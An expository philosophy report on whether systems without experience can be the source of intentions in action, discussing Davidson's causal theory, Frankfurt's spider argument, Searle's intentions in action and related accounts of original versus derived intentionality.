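# Whether Non-Conscious Systems Can Be the Source of Intentions in Action

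## The question and the terms it depends on

When a person reaches for a cup, their arm extends. The arm might move the same way while they sleep, because somebody has tickled or pulled it. Philosophers of action try to explain the difference between what a person does, as in the first case, and what happens to them, as in the second. Ludwig Wittgenstein put the problem in its best-known form, which also opens the discussion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, when he asked what remains if one subtracts the arm's going up from a person's raising it.

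A second fact that needs explaining is that the reaching belongs to the drinker, not to the drinker's biceps or to the host who put the cup on the table and said the tea was getting cold.

The question is whether a system with no experience at all could be the source of one of its movements in the way that a person reaching for a drink is the source of the reach. Such a system might be a robot, a computer program or, less obviously, a committee. The alternative is that whatever it does is really done by the people who built or used it, as a carpenter strikes the blow when using a hammer.

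Two kinds of intention are relevant to the reach. A prior intention is one that a person forms before acting. The drinker may have formed one five minutes ago by deciding to have some tea. A prior intention may never lead to action, as when someone plans to go out tonight but stays home. An intention in action guides an action while the agent performs it, whether or not the agent planned it. Someone deep in conversation may pick up a cup without first deciding to, and their hand still slows near the rim and shifts if the cup slides. Guidance is this control of a movement as it unfolds. It includes readiness to correct the movement even when, as often happens, no correction is needed.

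### The standard theory of action

The most widely held account of action is the causal theory, which Donald Davidson pioneered in 1963. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, without that being why he went. Davidson argued that only causation separates the two desires, since the desire for a haircut produced the trip and the desire for soda did not. More generally, the theory holds that an event is an action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Davidson showed why "in the right way" is needed by imagining a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope, knows that loosening his grip would do it, and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. The right mental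 states cause the right movement, but loosening his grip is not an action. Some defenders of the theory reply that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances, and the climber's was not, because his hand would have opened the same way had the rope been stickier. Others follow Harry Frankfurt and look for guidance during the movement instead of causes before it. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully spell out "the right way".

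The theory does not mention experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the theory's defenders hold that a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation, so that its beliefs, desires and intentions would cause the fitting movements in the right way. Machines are therefore neither included nor excluded by definition, and whether a machine can act intentionally depends on whether it has beliefs, desires and intentions.

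### Three senses of "source"

Calling the drinker the source of the reach could mean that the drinker is its first cause. Some philosophers hold that an action begins with an uncaused act of will. Others hold that it begins with the agent, through a causal power that does not reduce to events within the agent. Few philosophers accept either view. Uncaused acts of will are hard to reconcile with brains, in which every event has causes, and Davidson thought that naming the agent as the cause explained nothing. If "source" meant first cause, a machine with a designer would presumably not be the source of its actions, but the drinker might not be the source of the reach either.

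A source might also be an author, someone who endorses the action. David Velleman argued in 1992 that people can disown the motives that move them. He looked for a motive that no agent could disown, and settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Michael Bratman appealed instead to "self-governing policies", standing commitments about which desires to treat as reasons, which in his view have the authority to speak for the agent. This is a demanding standard. A smoker who hates the habit does not endorse reaching for the next cigarette, but still reaches for it. Alfred Mele replied to Velleman along these lines, arguing that an agent can participate in an action even when that participation is defective.

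This report uses "source" in a third sense, the source as guide. In this sense, the source of an action is the whole system that guides it, rather than a part of that system, its designer or its user. Circuits in the drinker's nervous system adjust the path of the hand without the drinker knowing how, but the drinker is still the source of the reach.

In tool use, one agent's intention sets the goal and something else is used to carry it out. Those who regard machines as tools can allow that a machine acts in a sense. They say it has derived agency, a power to act that it inherits entirely from a designer or operator. The opposite is original agency. In *Machine Intentions*, the philosopher Don Berkich describes this contrast as the counterpart of an older one about meaning.

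### Original and derived intentionality

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The word is misleading because intentionality has no special tie to acting on purpose. A belief that it rained in Lisbon yesterday has intentionality but no aim. Intentions have it too, since an intention to drink is about drinking. But Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality* that they are one example among many, no more essential to the topic than beliefs.

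Words, maps and fuel gauges are about things too. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) uses the example sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". On a common view, the ink marks are about Napoleon only because of their role in a language whose speakers have beliefs about him. This is derived intentionality, the aboutness that something has only because makers or users give it meaning. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on anyone's use or interpretation. John Searle calls it "intrinsic". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* summarises his general view that the meaning of language rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain.

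A machine whose meaning comes from its users can seem to have meaning of its own. If someone loads an encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions, naive users may feel that they are talking to somebody. Dennett and Haugeland observe that most people would still call it a tool, because its only goal, answering correctly, came from its users. Their more telling example is a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A genuine quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and if a metal slug produces the same state, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose the machine is then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa had the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal. The state now counts as correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and as a mistake when an American quarter does, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Whether the state is a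 mistake therefore depends on what people want the machine to detect.

Derived intentionality is real, in that the sentence about Napoleon does mean something, while "as-if" intentionality is only a manner of speaking. People say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, treats such remarks as metaphors that prove nothing about the thermostat or the door. He suggests that people talk this way naturally because tools are extensions of human purposes.

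### Two kinds of consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A being has it if there is something it is like to be in at least one of its states, such as tasting tea. In this report, "consciousness" on its own means phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not anyone experiences it. A delivery robot that plans its route around a low battery and reports its charge on request has information available in this way, but it may or may not feel anything. Access consciousness is easier to work with. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that several participants in a May 2026 symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, held by the research consortium IVADO, thought engineers could do more with "access to and integration of internal information" than with consciousness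 as a single phenomenon.

A non-conscious system has no phenomenal consciousness. An unconscious state, by contrast, belongs to a being that has experiences but does not experience that state. Davidson discussed a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. He held that the cook need not be aware of the relevant belief and desire at the time, as long as awareness of them would have led the cook to reason that the spice should go in. If Davidson was right, a conscious being can act on states outside its awareness, but it does not follow that a being with no awareness could have such states.

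### The argument for "no"

With these terms in place, the case against non-conscious sources is short.

1. To be the source of an action is to guide it by an intention in action of one's own.
2. Such an intention needs original intentionality.
3. Original intentionality needs consciousness.
4. So a non-conscious system is never the source of an action, only an instrument.

Premise 2 has an obvious appeal. An intention in action has to be about something, such as getting the cup to the lips. If a state inside a robot is about the cup only because an engineer decided that it should be, the aim seems to be the engineer's, and the robot seems no different from the drinks machine in Panama. A well-known defence of premise 3 is Searle's connection principle, which holds that a state is genuinely mental only if it could be conscious.

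The conclusion goes a little further than the premises, which, if true, establish only that a non-conscious system is never a source. A river is not a source of action either, yet it is nobody's instrument. To conclude that a non-conscious system is only an instrument, one has to add that whenever it does something that looks purposeful, somebody else's intention has set the goal.

Lacking experience (premise 2) and having borrowed content (premise 3) are separate defects. A system could have both, only the first, only the second, or neither, so there are four possible kinds of system.

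| | Has original intentionality | Has derived intentionality only |
|---|---|---|
| **Conscious** | A person reaching for a cup | An imagined creature that feels warmth and pain, but whose beliefs and goals have their content only by its makers' decree |
| **Not conscious** | A robot whose states got their content through learning or function, if this can happen without experience | The computerised encyclopedia |

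Premise 3 amounts to the claim that the lower left cell is empty. Under premise 2, nothing in the right-hand column can be a source, not even the creature that feels pain. One can reject either premise and keep the other.

Rejecting only premise 3 means putting something in the lower left cell, which several leading theories of content would permit. Among those Speaks lists, Fred Dretske's makes a state's content depend on what the state varied with during a learning period, Ruth Millikan's on its biological function, and Jerry Fodor's on its lawlike connections with properties in the world. None of these theories makes experience a condition for content. Philosophers have not agreed on any of them, and Millikan's would need a substitute for biology to apply to a robot. But if one of them is right, a system could have content of its own without being conscious.

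Someone who rejects premise 2 alone grants that a non-conscious system has only borrowed content, but holds that borrowed content can guide action. On this view, the aim came from elsewhere, but the system's own states now steer and correct the movement. A more radical option, and the one Dennett and Haugeland find most promising, is to deny that mental representations, including human ones, have any special original kind of aboutness. Anyone who agrees must either give up premise 2 or conclude that people are never the source of their intentions in action, even when they reach for a cup.

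### Believers and sceptics

Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) describes two camps in the debate over whether artificial systems can act, sceptics and believers. Dismissive sceptics think "the program decided" implies no more agency than "the detergent cleaned the stain". Many AI researchers are believers by default. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines the field as the study of agents that perceive and act, without defending the idea that a machine could be an agent. Wong thinks the debate has skipped a step, because asking whether a system's behaviour is an action or a mere happening presupposes that the system can act at all. Philosophers have rarely had to argue for that presupposition because nobody doubts that healthy adult humans can act.

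Believers who argue for their view tend to treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) describe it in terms of seven capacities, none of which is consciousness: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and the autonomy to exercise the other six without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light has some of these to a low degree, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room, and they see little reason to deny that either has some agency. They concede that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI systems and leave the sub-goals and plans to the machine. A vacuum cleaner might therefore have a modest degree of agency in this sense while its owner remained the source of the cleaning.

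The sceptics disagree about what is missing. At the IVADO symposium, Anandi Hattiangadi argued that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, reproduce statistical patterns in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Marion Korosec-Serfaty objected that artefacts receive their purposes from outside, whereas natural beings have theirs within themselves. Xabier Barandiaran requires an agent to maintain itself through interaction with its environment, as living organisms do, and called current AI a form of intelligence without agency. In Facal's account, none of the three based their argument on a lack of conscious experience, so a sceptic could reject premise 3 and still answer no.

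Others at the symposium were more open. Tegan Maharaj held that the forms of agency that matter for safety and governance often do not require consciousness, and Dominic Martin suspected that the threshold for agency is lower than people assume. Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal agency from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds reflection on them. He also warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, because biology and upbringing shape humans from outside too.

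Part of the difficulty is that philosophers begin with human intentional action. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that using it as the model makes it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary. The nine cases below therefore start with a much simpler animal.

- A spider moving its legs tests premise 1: is guidance, as Frankfurt thought, the mark of action?
- A man pacing a room while lost in thought also tests premise 1, through Searle's analysis of intentions that no plan precedes.
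- An anarchic hand, which grasps things against the wishes of the person it belongs to, tests the words "of one's own" in premise 1.
- A robot without experience tests premise 3.
- A spring gun, a guard robot and a remote-controlled android test the step from "never a source" to "only an instrument".
- A robot built to protect a sleeper for four centuries tests premise 2: can goals that began as a designer's become the robot's own?
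- A program that learns to play Atari games tests premise 3 again, since learning might supply content that nobody lent to the program.
- A committee whose decisions differ from its members' views tests the conclusion, because the members are conscious and the committee, presumably, is not.
- A language model that plans and acts tests all three premises together.

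## A spider moving its legs: guidance as the mark of action

When a spider walks across a table, it moves its legs. If somebody ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move, but the spider is not moving them. Harry Frankfurt compared these two cases in *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978). The comparison threatens premise 1 of the argument for "no", which says that the source of an action must guide it by an intention. If a spider has no intentions and is still the source of its walking, premise 1 is false.

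### The argument from spiders

The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* break his reasoning into five steps.

1. In the lives of spiders, there is a contrast between actions and mere happenings.
2. The contrast in human lives is the same.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So, from 1 and 3, intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So, from 2 and 4, intention cannot explain the contrast in humans either.

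The argument depends mostly on step 2. Frankfurt thinks a spider's walking is an action in the same sense as a person's raising an arm, though he accepts that people typically use higher faculties when they act and that spiders lack these faculties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the point, the spider directly controls its legs, and their movements have a purpose for it. So on his view, deliberation may make human action special, but it cannot be what makes a person's movement an action.

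Frankfurt argued against the causal theory. He objected only to the claim that having a particular kind of cause is part of what an action is, not to the claim that actions have causes. One of his reasons was the case of the climber whose nerves loosen his grip. Another, which *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* quotes, is that a theory limited to prior causes allows a person to lose "all connection with the movements of his body" just as the action begins. He also argued that people in the middle of an action can tell from what is happening now that they are acting. If actions differed from mere happenings only in their histories, people would have to infer from the movement's cause that they were acting.

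Causal theorists can reply that an intention need not stop working once the movement starts. An intention to swim the Channel keeps the swimmer going, and she stops if she abandons it. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, for example, require the agent's movements to follow a plan that forms part of the intention. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that this requirement leaves out control. He imagines that Ian plans a bullet's path in detail and shoots at Jen. Halfway there, an invisible superhero takes hold of the bullet and steers it along exactly that path. Everything goes as Ian planned, but Di Nucci thinks the superhero killed Jen, because Ian did not control the shot. The example works well against theories that require a match between plan and outcome, but less well against a theory that requires the intention itself to guide the action.

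### Readiness to correct

Frankfurt instead looked at the movement while it is happening. He called behaviour purposive if it is subject to adjustments that make up for interfering forces, provided that whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. A leaf floating down a stream may swing around a rock and return to the middle, but the current explains both the swerve and the return. If a draught pushes a spider's leg aside and the leg still lands on the thread, the draught explains only the push, and something in the spider explains the correction.

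An agent can guide a movement without making any adjustments to it. Frankfurt described a driver who is coasting downhill and is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. The driver may never touch the brake or turn the wheel, but the car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready to step in and could do so fairly effectively. In the same way, a spider guides a step even when nothing disturbs it. Di Nucci points out that this passive kind of control keeps the theory from being circular. If controlling a movement were itself an action, Frankfurt would be explaining action in terms of action.

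This definition does not mention experience. Frankfurt said that people are necessarily "in touch with" their movements when they act, which sounds like awareness. But if he meant felt awareness, by his own argument he would have to show that spiders have it too, or leave it out of the definition. Readiness to correct could exist in a creature or machine that felt nothing. The spider example does not prove that this ever happens, since nobody knows whether spiders feel anything.

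### The pupil and the disappearing agent

A person's pupils widen when the light fades and narrow when it returns. The mechanism compensates for changes, as Frankfurt's definition requires, but widening the pupils is not something the person does. Frankfurt saw this, and distinguished movements that an agent guides from movements that some other mechanism guides. He said much less about what makes guidance the agent's own. Guidance can even come from outside the body, as in *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*'s example of a web whose structure guides the spider walking on it.

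The causal theory faces a similar difficulty, called the problem of the disappearing agent. David Velleman complained that in this theory, psychological and physiological events happen inside a person, "but the person serves merely as the arena for these events". Reasons cause an intention and the intention causes a movement, without the person doing anything. Frankfurt's theory does not obviously solve this problem, because if a mechanism inside the spider makes the corrections, it is unclear what the spider itself does.

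Some causal theorists think it is confused to ask where the agent comes in, because the chain from reasons to movement simply is the agent's acting. To them, the question is like asking why water is H2O. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, answers that a theory of action still has to fit what people ordinarily believe about acting, including that agents control what they do. He also thinks Velleman and Michael Bratman misidentified the problem when they tried to solve it by adding reflection and planning to the causal story. Someone who reaches to open a window in a warm room may not have reflected at all, but is clearly active.

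A machine may not become an agent just because its designer no longer determines what it does. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) considers an imaginary computer whose designer has given it something like a desire. When the computer receives certain information, there is an 80% chance that it suppresses the desire and a 20% chance that it acts on it. The designer does not determine which will happen, but it is not clear that the computer controls this either.

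### Three answers and a thermostat

A thermostat meets Frankfurt's definition on a small scale. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat turns on the heating. The open window explains the cooling but not why the thermostat responds to it. The thermostat is also ready to respond on days when the temperature never changes. Unlike the pupil, it is not part of an animal that might be the real agent. But few people would call it the source of the warmth in the way that a spider is the source of its walking. A good account of what makes guidance the agent's own should include the spider, exclude the pupil, and justify either including or excluding the thermostat.

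Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, looks for the answer in psychology. A macaque searching bushes for raspberries guides its attention from place to place. If a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of its vision, its attention jumps there without its guidance. Buehler argues that the macaque guides its attention when its central executive system controls the shift. This system switches between tasks, keeps relevant memories active and suppresses distractions. In one experiment he cites, people who searched a display while doing calculations or generating random numbers attended to distractors more often than usual. Buehler takes this to show that the search needs the executive. He thinks the executive's control belongs to the whole animal because the executive coordinates the animal's other systems in pursuit of the animal's goals. The visual system, by contrast, normally detects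 edges without influence from those goals, and the same is presumably true of the reflex that widens the pupil.

A thermostat has no central executive, because it has no other task to switch to and no distractions to suppress. But the spider might not have one either, since Buehler says nobody knows whether spiders can switch tasks or suppress distractions. He therefore conjectures more broadly that an agent guides a movement only if a central structure that coordinates the agent's subsystems controls the movement. The structure need not be psychological, and he mentions that even the membrane of a single-celled organism might count. A simple thermostat would still not meet this condition, since it has hardly any subsystems to coordinate, but a controller that balanced the heating, ventilation and humidity of a large building might. The conjecture therefore rules out the thermostat because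 it is too simple, not because it is a machine. Meeting the condition would not make the building's controller an agent, because Buehler is describing only part of what guidance consists in.

Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, proposes that an action is a movement that the mover controls, and sets three conditions for control.

- **Aim:** the mover represents the movement as something to bring about, and this representation belongs to the mover and not just to one of its parts.
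- **Modal support:** success is not a fluke. The movement would still have matched the aim if the circumstances, or the aim itself, had been slightly different.
- **Explanation:** the aim helps to explain the success, either through the mover's own body and mind or through outside things that the mover uses as means.

The pupil example fails because it involves no aim. The third condition deals with a different kind of case. Suppose you intend to kick your leg, and a mind-reading doctor, wanting to grant your wish, immediately taps your knee with a hammer. Your leg kicks as you intended, and the doctor is skilled enough to have made it kick despite various obstacles. But the doctor, not you, controlled the kick, because you were not using the doctor as a means. If you had known about the doctor's powers and relied on them, both of you would have controlled it.

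Kelley also denies that every action needs the kind of guidance Frankfurt describes. A leopard acts when it attacks its prey, adjusting all the way, but a frog also acts when it shoots out its tongue at a fly in a single flick. In Kelley's view, Frankfurt's theory describes one form of control and lacks an aim condition. Kelley suspects that the condition is missing because Frankfurt never fully worked out what makes guidance the agent's. Kelley suggests that guidance is the agent's when one of the agent's aims directs it.

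Kelley considers a heating and ventilation system and leaves the verdict open. The system might not represent anything as something to bring about, in which case people only talk as if it had aims. If it does have aims, they might belong to whoever built it. Kelley does not require aims to be conscious, so a lack of experience would not settle the matter by itself. Kelley also leaves open what it takes for an aim to belong to a system. The question of whose guidance it is has therefore become one of whose aim it is, and premise 2 is relevant here because it requires original intentionality.

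McAdam appeals instead to a norm for the whole agent. When a quarterback throws a pass and a receiver carries the ball into the end zone, the team scores, because the rules of the game give each player a role in what the team does. McAdam thinks animals have a comparable structure. The functions of an animal's parts depend on the kind of life its species leads, and a movement belongs to the whole animal when it comes from a part whose job is to put the animal in pursuit of its good. In humans, he argues, this part is the faculty of desire. His account relies heavily on desire to distinguish actions from other beneficial movements, since it is also good for an animal that its pupils widen in the dark.

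McAdam applies the same structure to robots, which makes the thermostat hard to exclude. Its purpose is to keep the room at a certain temperature, and it has a switch whose function is to serve that purpose. To exclude it for lacking desires, McAdam would have to explain what plays the part of desire in a robot. Excluding it because its purpose came from its makers would exclude the robot too. Tyler Burge avoids the problem by tying the standard for the simplest kind of action to an organism's biological needs, which a tick has and a thermostat does not. The case of the robot that protects a sleeper raises the further question of whether something people built could have norms of its own.

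None of these accounts excludes the thermostat simply because it feels nothing.

### Might spiders have intentions?

Frankfurt treated it as obvious that spiders have no intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* casts doubt on this with experiments on *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. Researchers put a *Portia* on top of a pole from which it could see a lure made from a dead spider. The lure was too far to leap to, so the *Portia* had to climb down to the floor, where it could no longer see the lure, and then choose which of two other poles to climb. It had never taken or seen these routes before, and sometimes it had to start by walking directly away from the lure. It still chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one.

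Planning a route may not be enough for having intentions. Buehler, whom the lecture quotes, thinks spiders very likely have no conceptual intentions. But after these experiments it would be rash to take step 3 for granted. The lecture argues that if spiders have intentions, step 3 is false, and if they don't, some other kind of state guides their legs, which casts doubt on step 2. The contrast between acting and being moved might depend on intentions in humans and on something else in spiders, so there would be two similar contrasts rather than one.

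The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Red things and blue things are both coloured, though in different ways, and Kelley thinks control works like this too. A person's walking and a spider's walking could both be actions in the same general sense, even if an intention controls one and a simpler state controls the other. Frankfurt could therefore keep step 2. He would have shown that intention is not the mark of action in general, though it might still be the mark of the kind of action that people find most interesting in themselves.

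Guidance can, in principle, occur without intention. O'Brien imagines a bee that has no desire for nectar. Detecting nectar nearby triggers its flight, and it keeps trying to reach the nectar despite plenty of evidence that something is blocking the way. Such a bee could still correct its course in a gust of wind, so its flight would be purposive in Frankfurt's sense, but it is hard to find anything in the bee that deserves to be called an intention.

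Whether premise 1 is true therefore depends on what counts as an intention. If intentions have to be parts of plans, a spider that never plans could still be the source of its walking, and premise 1 is false. But if an intention in action only has to represent a movement and guide it as it happens, the spider may have one every time it takes a step.

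## Pacing a room while lost in thought: what an intention in action is

People often act without planning to. John Searle describes sitting in a chair, thinking about a philosophical problem, and suddenly getting up and pacing about the room. He never decided to pace, but pacing is still something he does rather than something that happens to him. An action therefore doesn't need a prior intention.

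Searle dealt with such cases in *Intentionality* (1983) by separating prior intentions from intentions in action. As Pacherie explains in *The content of intentions* (2000), he came to hold that a movement is an action if and only if an intention in action causes it, whether or not there was a prior intention. The theory also answers Frankfurt's complaint about prior causes, because an intention in action lasts as long as the movement does.

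Searle attributes an intention to the pacer, rather than restlessness alone, because absent-minded actions can succeed or fail just as deliberate ones can. In *The Phenomenological Illusion*, Searle (2005) compares walking to the door without thinking about it with walking there while concentrating on the walk. The two feel different, but in both cases the walker succeeds only if his intention makes his body move. If the pacer's legs stopped responding, he would have failed at something, whereas a sleeper whose arm doesn't twitch when tickled has not.

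### What the intention is about

Searle analyses intentions through their conditions of satisfaction, which are what must be the case for an intention to succeed. Beliefs have such conditions too, since a belief that it is raining is true only if it is raining. But beliefs and intentions differ in their direction of fit. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man buying groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the shopping. Beliefs and perceptions are like the detective's list because they are supposed to fit the world, while desires and intentions are like the shopper's list because the world is supposed to fit them.

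Intentions also place stricter conditions than desires on how the world comes to fit them. Someone who wants a door to be open gets what they want no matter who opens it. But as Dardis (2011) points out in *Conscious Intentions*, an intention to open the door does not succeed if somebody else opens it, or if the person with the intention knocks it open by accident. The intention itself has to cause the door to open. Searle calls this feature causal self-reference. Perceptions also have it, but with the direction of causation reversed, since a person sees a hummingbird only if the hummingbird causes that very experience.

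For raising an arm, the contents of the two kinds of intention are roughly these:

- **Prior intention:** this prior intention causes an intention in action, which causes my arm to go up.
- **Intention in action:** this intention in action causes my arm to go up.

The prior intention is about the whole action, which consists of a movement and an intention in action. Since the intention in action is itself one of these parts, it is about only the movement. Searle adds that a prior intention represents an action in its absence, much as a memory represents a flower, while an intention in action presents the movement directly, as seeing presents the flower. The intention in action is also more specific. Someone can decide to raise an arm without deciding how fast to raise it or whether the hand or the forearm should lead, but something has to settle these details once the arm starts to rise.

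### The magnet in the ceiling

Searle's theory explains why Davidson's nervous climber did not act: no intention in action loosened his grip.

The theory has more trouble when the chain goes wrong after an intention in action has formed. In a case that Pacherie adapts from Searle, electrodes on a man's scalp detect when he forms an intention in action to raise his arm. They then turn on a magnet in the ceiling, which attracts his metal watch and pulls up his arm. His arm goes up because of his intention in action, as the formula above requires, yet Searle himself would hesitate to say that the intention succeeded. The obvious explanation is that the intention did not cause the movement in the right way, but Davidson despaired of spelling out what "in the right way" means.

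Pacherie responds by including the route in the intention's content. The intention is about the arm going up through a certain bodily process, and being pulled by a magnet is a different process. This handles the magnet, but a paralysed person who has learned to move a robotic arm through implanted electrodes also seems to be acting, though the route is just as unusual. Pacherie could reply that training has changed the process the person's intention is about. Kelley's account of control gives a simpler answer, because the prosthesis user relies on the device as a means and the man with the watch does not.

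### William James's patient

William James describes a patient who has no feeling in one arm. A doctor asks him to close his eyes and raise it, while somebody holds it down without his knowledge. When he opens his eyes, he is surprised to find that the arm hasn't moved. On Searle's analysis, the patient has an intention in action that fails, so the intention must be distinct from the movement.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield produced the reverse by applying an electrode to patients' motor cortex. The patients felt their hands move but did not feel that they themselves were moving them. They lacked what Searle calls the experience of acting, which James's patient had. This experience cannot be the feeling of a limb in motion, because James's patient had no such feeling.

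In *Intentionality*, Searle distinguishes the intention in action from the experience of acting, though these cases may suggest that they are identical. He says that the two have the same content, and that one has the experience when the intention is conscious. But he also says that people sometimes act intentionally without the experience, so the intention can occur alone. Pacherie reads him this way too. Cunning (1999), in *Agency and Consciousness*, takes Searle to be a leading defender of the view that awareness of what one is doing is always part of the action, and objects that some agents are not aware of what they are doing at all. Searle's explicit exception for intentions without experience counts against Cunning's reading.

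The exception does little to support the idea that machines could have intentions in action, at least on Searle's own view. The person pacing has many other experiences, and under Searle's connection principle their unconscious intention counts as mental only because it could have been conscious. A robot with no experiences could not meet that condition.

Dardis argues that intentions in action are at least sometimes conscious. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had claimed that all consciousness, including the consciousness of acting, is perceptual. He thought that people feel they are acting when their sensory input matches their motor system's predictions. Dardis replies that a signal of a match, like the detective's list, is supposed to fit what has happened, whereas an intention has the opposite direction of fit. If all consciousness were perceptual, people could be conscious of their actions,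 but their intentions would never be conscious. Dardis calls this position coherent but thinks that consequence is very hard to accept. Dardis grants, though, that in much unreflective action people may perceive what they are doing while their intention stays unconscious. The pacer may be an example.

### Does an intention refer to itself?

Several philosophers, including Tyler Burge, agree that an intention succeeds only if it causes the movement, but deny that this requirement is part of what the intention is about. If it were, a toddler reaching for a toy would seem to need a thought about intentions and causes. Alfred Mele argues that the main arguments that intentions refer to themselves fail. When somebody intends to clean the stove today, the intention appears to be about the stove and the cleaning, not about itself. The causal requirement could come from the nature of intentions rather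 than from their content.

Searle replies that his critics confuse what an intention represents with how it represents it. A philosopher needs the words "this intention causes" to state the conditions of satisfaction, but the toddler can have the intention without those words or concepts. Searle also uses "representation" for anything that has conditions of satisfaction, whether or not it resembles a sentence or a picture. Pacherie accepts the distinction but thinks Searle still has to explain how an intention could refer to itself without concepts.

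Pacherie looks for the explanation in the neuroscience of movement, drawing on Marc Jeannerod's work on motor representations, the brain states that prepare and control movements. These represent the body as something that exerts force, and objects in terms of what one can do with them. The same shape might be represented as an elongated rectangle for recognition, but as something to pick up between thumb and forefinger for grasping. One patient with brain damage could no longer recognise objects, yet she reached for them accurately and shaped her hand to fit their size and form. Her case shows that what guides a hand can differ from what a person can recognise. Pacherie still warns against completely separating the system that guides action from the one that recognises objects, since picking a red apple from among green ones requires colour information from the recognition system.

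The content of an intention in action also develops during the action. When someone reaches for a glass of water, their intention at first contains only estimates of the arm's path, the shape of the hand and the force needed to lift the glass. Feedback makes these estimates more exact, and that feedback exists only because the intention has already set the arm in motion.

Pacherie uses the perceptual content of an intention in action to explain its self-reference. Suppose a speaker forms an intention in action to drink, but a loud noise distracts her before she moves. Five minutes later, she forms a new intention and drinks from the same glass. The movement is the one she first intended, but her first intention did not succeed. On Pacherie's account, that is because it was tied to what she perceived at the time, as part of a process leading from that perception to the drink, and no such process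 took place. The intention refers to itself only in the sense that its perceptual parts tie it to one particular process. Pacherie concludes that Searle was right that self-reference comes from the content, but wrong if he thought it was something extra that nothing simpler could explain.

Jeannerod thought that people are normally unaware of their motor representations, and that these become conscious when something delays or blocks the movement. If so, the states that best fit Searle's description of an intention in action usually guide movement without being experienced. That makes experience look less important for guidance, though all this evidence comes from conscious beings.

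### Is the intention a separate part?

Both Searle and Pacherie treat an intention in action as a state that causes limb movements. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, thinks this is wrong. Suppose a woman at a kerb intends to cross when the light turns green. On Searle's theory, the green light makes her prior intention start producing new intentions in action, each about her limbs. McDowell finds it more natural to say that her prior intention becomes an intention in action, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and is still about crossing the street.

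Halfway across, she also intends to reach the other side, which is still in the future. Brian O'Shaughnessy raised this point against Searle, who responded that a shrinking remainder of the prior intention keeps producing new intentions in action as she walks. McDowell thinks a single intention is enough. It persists as more of the crossing falls behind her, and it takes a new shape when she places a foot carefully on uneven ground. The intention "just is the acting", described in a way that brings out its psychological side, rather than a separate cause of her movements.

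McDowell offers this as a simpler alternative and does not claim to have refuted Searle. James's patient is a difficult case for him. The patient seemed to do everything on his side that raising an arm requires, yet there was no arm-raising for his intention to be identical with. McDowell could say that the patient's intention never became an intention in action, but then he needs another account of what the patient was doing when he thought he was raising his arm.

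The disagreement affects how one would look for intentions in a machine. On Searle's view, one should look for an internal state with the right content that causes and guides the movement. If McDowell is right, there is no such component to find, and one should ask whether the behaviour as a whole shows practical rationality. He says this depends on several abilities, including keeping track of time and of one's progress, and moving one's limbs as the task requires. A machine could have some version of each, but McDowell would ask whether they amounted to rational thought.

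### Knowing without looking

McDowell takes much of his approach from Anscombe, who began with a question rather than with inner causes. For her, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. "To get to the bank" answers that question, and so does "no particular reason". But someone who says "I didn't know I was doing that" denies that the question applies.

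This test relies on what Anscombe called practical knowledge. According to John Schwenkler's summary of her view, which Zhang and Varshney repeat in *Conceptualizing Agency*, people who act intentionally know what they are doing and can explain why, both without observing themselves. A man sketching a robot may have to look to see whether the line is straight, but he doesn't have to watch his hand to know that he is drawing a robot. This knowledge has limits. As McDowell notes, people who walk without difficulty do not know what their hips and knees are doing at each moment, so what they do intentionally is something like moving as walking requires.

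Searle and Anscombe may disagree about the pacer. If a colleague asks why he is pacing and he answers that it helps him think, both would call the pacing intentional. But he might be so absorbed that he says, sincerely, "Oh, I didn't realise I was." In that case, he was not pacing intentionally by Anscombe's test, but on Searle's theory he could have had an intention in action all along. Jerome Wakefield and Hubert Dreyfus suggest reducing this conflict by distinguishing knowing what one is doing from knowing that one is acting, a distinction Pacherie adopts. The pacer may have lost track of what he was doing, but he would not have felt that somebody was pushing him around the room.

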